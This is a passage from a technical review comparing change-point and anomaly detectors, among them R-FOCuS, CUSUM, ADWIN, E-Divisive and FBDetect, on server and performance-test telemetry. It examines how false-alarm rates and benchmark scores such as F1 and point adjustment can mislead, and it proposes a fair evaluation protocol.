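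In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replace the missing labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. In their experiments, the method controlled false alarms and detected several kinds of harmful change. It depends on the second model continuing to recognise likely errors after the data change. If a bug makes the first model produce a new kind of error, the estimated error rate could stay the same, and the sequential test would then have no evidence to accumulate.

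## How false-alarm rates compare on real telemetry

In simulations, researchers can set every detector to the same average run length (ARL) and then compare delays. They seldom do this on recorded telemetry, where most tests report precision and recall, as Deng and colleagues did for Minder. Neither measures how often a healthy stream will raise a false alarm.

### R-FOCuS and HTM on Amazon servers

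Romano and colleagues compared R-FOCuS, the version of FOCuS that tolerates outliers, with Numenta's HTM on records of CPU usage from Amazon servers. HTM is a neural network that had the best results on these data at the time. The records come from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, in which experts marked the anomalies by hand.

| Detector | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FOCuS | 7 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
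| HTM | 13 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

HTM was slightly faster to detect most anomalies. R-FOCuS needed far less computation, about 2 milliseconds for 3,000 readings compared with four minutes.

The difference in false detections is only weak evidence that the detectors' true rates differ. If the rates were the same, 20 false detections would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about one time in four. The figures for R-FOCuS are also slightly inconsistent. The smallest number of anomalies that fits both recall values is 17, of which R-FOCuS would have found 14 and HTM 13. HTM's 13 correct and 13 false detections then give its reported precision of 0.50, but R-FOCuS's 14 correct and 7 false detections give 0.67, not the reported 0.58. Romano and colleagues also appear to swap the definitions of precision and recall in their text. The table probably follows the usual definitions, because otherwise both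 detectors would have missed almost half the anomalies, and the text describes both as successful on most series.

The detectors could use the first 15% of each series for tuning, since it contained no anomalies. Romano and colleagues set the first R-FOCuS threshold at 1.5 times the largest value of the statistic in that period, which is 450 readings long in a series of 3,000. Because ARL grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, multiplying a level reached once every 450 readings by 1.5 gives an ARL of about 450^1.5, or 9,500 readings. That is enough for a short test series, but at one reading every 10 seconds it would mean a false alarm about every 26 hours.

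After each detection, R-FOCuS started again from the estimated change-point with a higher threshold. The threshold rose by a factor of

log(t) / log(t − s),

where t is the position of the latest change-point and s that of the one before. For change-points at readings 1,000 and 1,100 the factor is 1.52, while for 1,000 and 3,000 it is only 1.05. This suppresses bursts of false alarms, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to later faults. The seven false detections therefore don't describe a detector with a constant threshold.

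A detection counted as correct if it fell within 5% of the series length on either side of the anomaly. For 3,000 readings, that allows an alarm to be up to 150 readings early or late. The window around a single anomaly covers about 12% of the part of the series used for testing, so if five alarms went off at random times, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one counted as correct. Romano and colleagues do not state how many days of data the test covered, so the counts cannot be converted into false alarms per stream per day.

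### Benchmarks with labelled change-points

*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), from the Alan Turing Institute, tested 14 algorithms on 37 series from many fields. Five people marked the changes in each series. The benchmark measures how well an algorithm locates changes in a stored series, but not how long it takes to raise an alarm. A false-alarm rate per day would mean little for series from such different sources.

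Researchers have since reused its tools on software performance tests, which a company runs on successive versions of its software. Each result is one reading, so the streams resemble step times with long gaps between readings. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) used 174 such series, labelled by eleven Mozilla engineers. The next table gives some of its results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over the series. Precision and recall are for the tuned settings where there are any.

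| Method | F1, default settings | F1, tuned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Divisive | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mozilla's current method | 0.71 | – | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No alarms at all | 0.41 | – | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| CUSUM | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

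A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.41 because the scoring software adds the first reading to every list of change-points, including the detector's own. This avoids division by zero, but it gives every method one correct answer per series. CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN scored below 0.41 even after tuning.

That result is weaker evidence about false alarms than it seems, because the software counts a detection as correct only if it lies within five readings of a labelled change. A live detector with an alarm level of 5 can react that quickly only to shifts of about two standard deviations or more. If it needs 25 readings to find a smaller shift, the software records both a false alarm and a missed change. E-Divisive, which analyses the whole stored series, and Bayesian detection can assign a change to an earlier reading. ADWIN can also do this to some extent, so the five-reading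 rule explains less of its low score.

Mozilla's current method almost never raises a false alarm because it looks only for large changes. It uses a t-test to compare the 12 readings after a possible change with the 12 to 24 before it, and requires a t-value of at least 7, which means a shift of about 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations. The change must also exceed 2%. The method has to wait for the 12 later readings, which takes two days if tests run every four hours.

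These scores are all approximate because the engineers who labelled the data often disagreed. Of the 5,781 changes they marked, 22% were not supported by anyone else who labelled the same series, and only 24% were supported by everyone who did. For precision, an alarm counted as correct if any engineer had marked a change nearby, which favours sensitive detectors.

A larger study, *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, October 2026), compared 12 algorithms on 1,500 series from MongoDB, SAP and Oracle that 14 specialists had labelled. Results varied considerably between the companies' testing systems, and the best settings raised F1 by 28% on average. An operator therefore can't assume that the best detector for one company's telemetry, or its settings, will suit another's. Data preparation also differs. For the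 Oracle series, Costa and colleagues discarded the first half of each benchmark run as warm-up and averaged the rest into one reading, which removes much of the noise before detection.

### False alarms in production systems

*Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021) recounts that MongoDB, a database company, first flagged performance changes above a fixed threshold, usually 10%. According to Besbes and colleagues, up to 99% of that system's alerts were false. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (2020) describes the system's replacement, in which E-Divisive proposes change-points and a person reviews them. Daly, Ingo and colleagues report in that paper that the false-positive rate fell dramatically. The 99% figure is a share of alerts, so converting it to a daily rate of false alarms requires the number of alerts per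 day.

The new approach handled short episodes poorly. *Hunter* (2023), a paper on a similar tool, describes slowdowns that developers quickly reverse as a known problem for change-point detection. A short episode barely changes the averages of the long stretches on either side, so an algorithm that searches for the best single division of a series can miss it. Results can also change as new data arrive. MongoDB's system stores every point it has flagged so that a change does not disappear from the results while a developer is still fixing it. A test that replays telemetry has to specify whether to count the alarms as they first appeared or the final list of change-points.

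Between May 2023 and May 2024, Mozilla's system raised 17,989 alerts on 5,655 series and combined them into 3,912 groups, one for each software revision. Engineers judged 2,203 groups real and 488 false, and had not settled the other 1,221, so there were at least 1.3 false groups a day. If false groups were of average size, they contained about 2,200 alerts, or roughly 0.001 per series per day. That is one false alert per series about every two and a half years, or every nine months if all the unsettled groups were also false. The true rate per series is probably lower, because the count of 5,655 leaves out series with no alerts.

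This daily rate is low in large part because the readings are far apart. With a reading every four hours, one false alarm in two and a half years is about one per 5,500 readings. At the same rate per reading, a stream with a reading every 10 seconds would raise about 1.6 false alarms a day.

The largest system with published counts is FBDetect, which monitors about 800,000 streams at Meta, including processor use, latency and error rates. It finds the most likely change-point in a recent stretch of data and tests it at the 1% significance level (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *FBDetect*). One configuration does this every two hours, so if the 1% were exact, a healthy stream would produce a candidate about every eight days. The real rate should be higher, because the point being tested is already the most suspicious one in the stretch.

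FBDetect therefore relies on filtering after detection. For FrontFaaS, a service on more than half a million servers, it found 3.96 million possible jumps in one month. Filtering out changes that had already gone away left about 10,800. Removing daily cycles, small changes, duplicates and resource use that had only moved from one part of the program to another left about 210. A separate detector for gradual change added about 12 more.

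Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the month's 217 reports and judged 21 of those false. If the same share applies to the rest, FrontFaaS had about 65 false reports, or two a day. The number could be as low as 21, or as high as 168 (almost six a day) if every report without a confirmed fault was false. The total of 800,000 streams covers hundreds of services, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per stream for FrontFaaS. Of the 21 confirmed false reports, 15 came from work that had moved within the program and only one from a temporary spike, so better noise models would have prevented few of them.

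Yoon and colleagues say that typical change-point algorithms would have a 99.7% false-positive rate in this environment. That figure is the share of candidates that the filter removed, rather than the share confirmed to be false. The filter also removes real intermittent faults, since most of them look like temporary disturbances that have recovered.

Yoon and colleagues' comparison of FBDetect with EGADS, Yahoo's anomaly detector, has a similar limitation. They took 107 streams in which FBDetect had reported a change and about 35,000 in which it had not. On inspection, 76 of the 107 reports were real. FBDetect's false-positive rate was 0.09%. The only EGADS algorithm with a rate below 2% missed 84% of the real changes. But all 76 real changes came from FBDetect's own reports, and they assumed that it had missed none. If EGADS found a real change in one of the other 35,000 streams, they counted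 it as a false positive.

Records from computer networks show how little one can learn from such counts. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) cites a deployment that monitored 20 service disruptions and raised 52 false positives from December 2022 onwards. The next table lists the rates that can be estimated from these records.

| Record | False alarms | Per day | Per stream per day |
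|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon processor data | 7 for R-FOCuS, 13 for HTM | unknown | unknown |
| Mozilla, one year | at least 488 groups | at least 1.3 groups | about 0.001 alerts |
| FrontFaaS, one month | about 65 | about 2 | unknown |
| Network deployment | 52 | at least 0.04 | unknown |

None of these records comes from a training cluster.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Anjum's document is a September 2026 Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one engineer's proposal rather than a standard, and it expires in March 2027. It is useful here because it lists ways a poor detector can still score well.

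One problem is the labels. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh have argued that popular benchmarks contain mislabelled anomalies and others so obvious that almost any rule finds them. Anjum cites their work to warn that such defects make detectors look better than they are. Missing labels can make a detector look worse. If it raises one false alarm in 100 stream-days and also finds two real faults that nobody labelled, its measured false-alarm rate will be three times the true rate.

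Some researchers also use *point adjustment*, which credits a detector with every reading in an episode if it flags at least one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 readings belong to one long fault, and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. It flags about 10 faulty readings and 90 healthy ones, so its F1 is 0.02. After point adjustment, all 1,000 faulty readings count as found, precision rises to 92%, and F1 rises to 0.96. Point adjustment especially inflates scores for slow faults, because a random alarm is more likely to land in a long episode. The draft forbids the practice and cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that a random score can rank above a useful detector after point adjustment.

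F1 also depends on how common anomalies are. A program that flags everything has an F1 of

2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of anomalous readings. This is 0.57 when p is 40% and about 0.10 when p is 5%. In Anjum's own study of eight detectors on two test systems, three scored 0.58, exactly what they would have scored by flagging everything. Their F1 looked respectable even though they tended to rate healthy periods as more anomalous than faulty ones.

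The best detector in that study had an F1 of 0.906 when about 41% of the one-minute windows were faulty. Its F1 fell to 0.670 when it was rescored as though only 5% were faulty. If the threshold was the same in both cases, these scores imply that it found about 87% of faulty windows and flagged 3.9% of healthy ones. At one window per minute, a healthy stream would produce about 56 false flags a day, too many for operators to handle across thousands of streams.

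Tuning on the test data also makes the scores optimistic. Besbes and colleagues chose their tuned settings on the same 174 series they used for scoring. They also report an upper bound, for which they chose the best setting separately for each series. This raises CUSUM's F1 from 0.31 to 0.52 and ADWIN's from 0.30 to 0.49. Because they also optimised precision and recall separately, binary segmentation has perfect precision and recall but an F1 of only 0.81. These upper-bound figures are not estimates of expected performance.

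Good ranking on one dataset may also fail to carry over to another. Anjum's best detector had a 96% chance of ranking a random faulty window above a random healthy one, but on an independent dataset the chance was between 33% and 52%. Guessing would give 50%.

Above all, the benchmarks contain few slow or intermittent faults. The Turing benchmark defines a change-point as abrupt. Anjum injected five-minute faults, each followed by five minutes of recovery. With a reading every 10 seconds, a five-minute fault has only 30 readings, so a shift must be at least 0.9 standard deviations to reach a strength of 5. The ability to find a shift of 0.2 standard deviations over two hours would therefore not improve a detector's score.

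### A fair test

A useful comparison would first give every detector the same false-alarm rate on healthy telemetry, then add faults whose size and timing are known. It could work as follows:

1. **Set the thresholds.** The tester replays healthy telemetry in its original order and adjusts each detector to the same target, such as one false alarm per stream every 100 days. All detectors follow the same rules for restarting and for combining repeated alarms.
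2. **Check the rate on later data.** Measuring a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 false alarms, or 2,500 stream-days at this target. That could be 100 streams over 25 days, but more if the streams move together.
3. **Inject the faults.** The tester adds jumps, ramps and repeated episodes to healthy telemetry that played no part in setting the thresholds. Start times vary over the day and week.
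4. **Score the alarms.** For each fault, the tester reports the share of injections detected within one hour, one day and ten days.

Jumps could range from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations, and ramps from 0.0001 to 0.001 standard deviations per reading. For intermittent faults, the tester should vary episode length separately from the duty cycle, because faults that last 10 readings in every 50 and 100 in every 500 have the same duty cycle but suit different detectors. Adding a constant imitates a longer step time reasonably well, but for error counts the tester would raise the probability of failure instead. Real faults can also change the spread of a stream or affect several streams at once, so some injections should be physical, such as lowering a GPU's clock speed on a recorded schedule.

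The score should include missed faults. A detector that finds only the easiest tenth of faults can have a very short average delay, but it will detect only a small share of all faults within a day. The draft also calls for the whole distribution of delays, because an alarm that arrives after users have complained is of little use. The tester also needs a control without injected faults, because at one false alarm per 100 days, about 10% of healthy streams would raise an alarm within ten days by chance. With 400 injections of each fault, a measured detection rate of 80% would be accurate to about four percentage points.

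Anjum would instead rank detectors mainly by AUC-ROC, the probability that a detector scores a random faulty window above a random healthy one. This avoids choosing a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. On a stream with 8,640 readings a day, one false alarm a day is a false-positive rate of 0.012%. Two detectors can have the same AUC-ROC and perform very differently at that rate.

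The draft's rules for handling data would suit either approach. Under these rules, testers should put each fault run entirely in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring windows from the same run resemble each other. To measure an improvement, they should run the old and new detectors on the same data.

### Methods and fault shapes

No published test compares these methods on real telemetry at the same false-alarm rate. In the table, "measured" means someone tested the method on recorded data, while "inferred" means the entry rests on theory or simulation. The measured scores come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

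| Method | Lasting jump | Slow ramp | Repeated short episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCuS and R-FOCuS | Measured: recall of 0.82 on processor anomalies of mixed shapes | Inferred: about 4% slower than a slope detector | Inferred: adds up evidence through the average shift |
| CUSUM | Measured: F1 of 0.31 on Mozilla's series | Inferred: good if the assumed shift is small | Inferred: adds up evidence only if the assumed shift is less than twice the average shift |
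| ADWIN | Measured: found 40–55% of jumps inserted into shuffled real data | Measured: found 10–34% of gradual changes inserted into the same data | Inferred: loses its healthy baseline during long episodes |
| Bayesian online detection | Measured: F1 of 0.67 on Mozilla's series | Inferred: divides the ramp into steps | Inferred: treats each episode as a new change |
| E-Divisive | Measured: F1 of 0.74 on Mozilla's series | Inferred: divides the ramp into steps | Reported from practice: can miss changes that soon reverse |
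| FBDetect | Measured: 49 of 70 judged reports were real, nearly all of them probably jumps | Measured as a count only: about 12 reports a month for FrontFaaS | Inferred: removes most episodes as temporary |
| Minder | Measured: found 88% of confirmed machine faults | Inferred: poor, because it compares eight-second windows | Inferred: misses episodes shorter than four minutes |
| E-detectors | Inferred: slower than a CUSUM with the correct model | Inferred: no response until the mean passes the healthy limit | Inferred: adds up evidence only if the average stays above the healthy limit |
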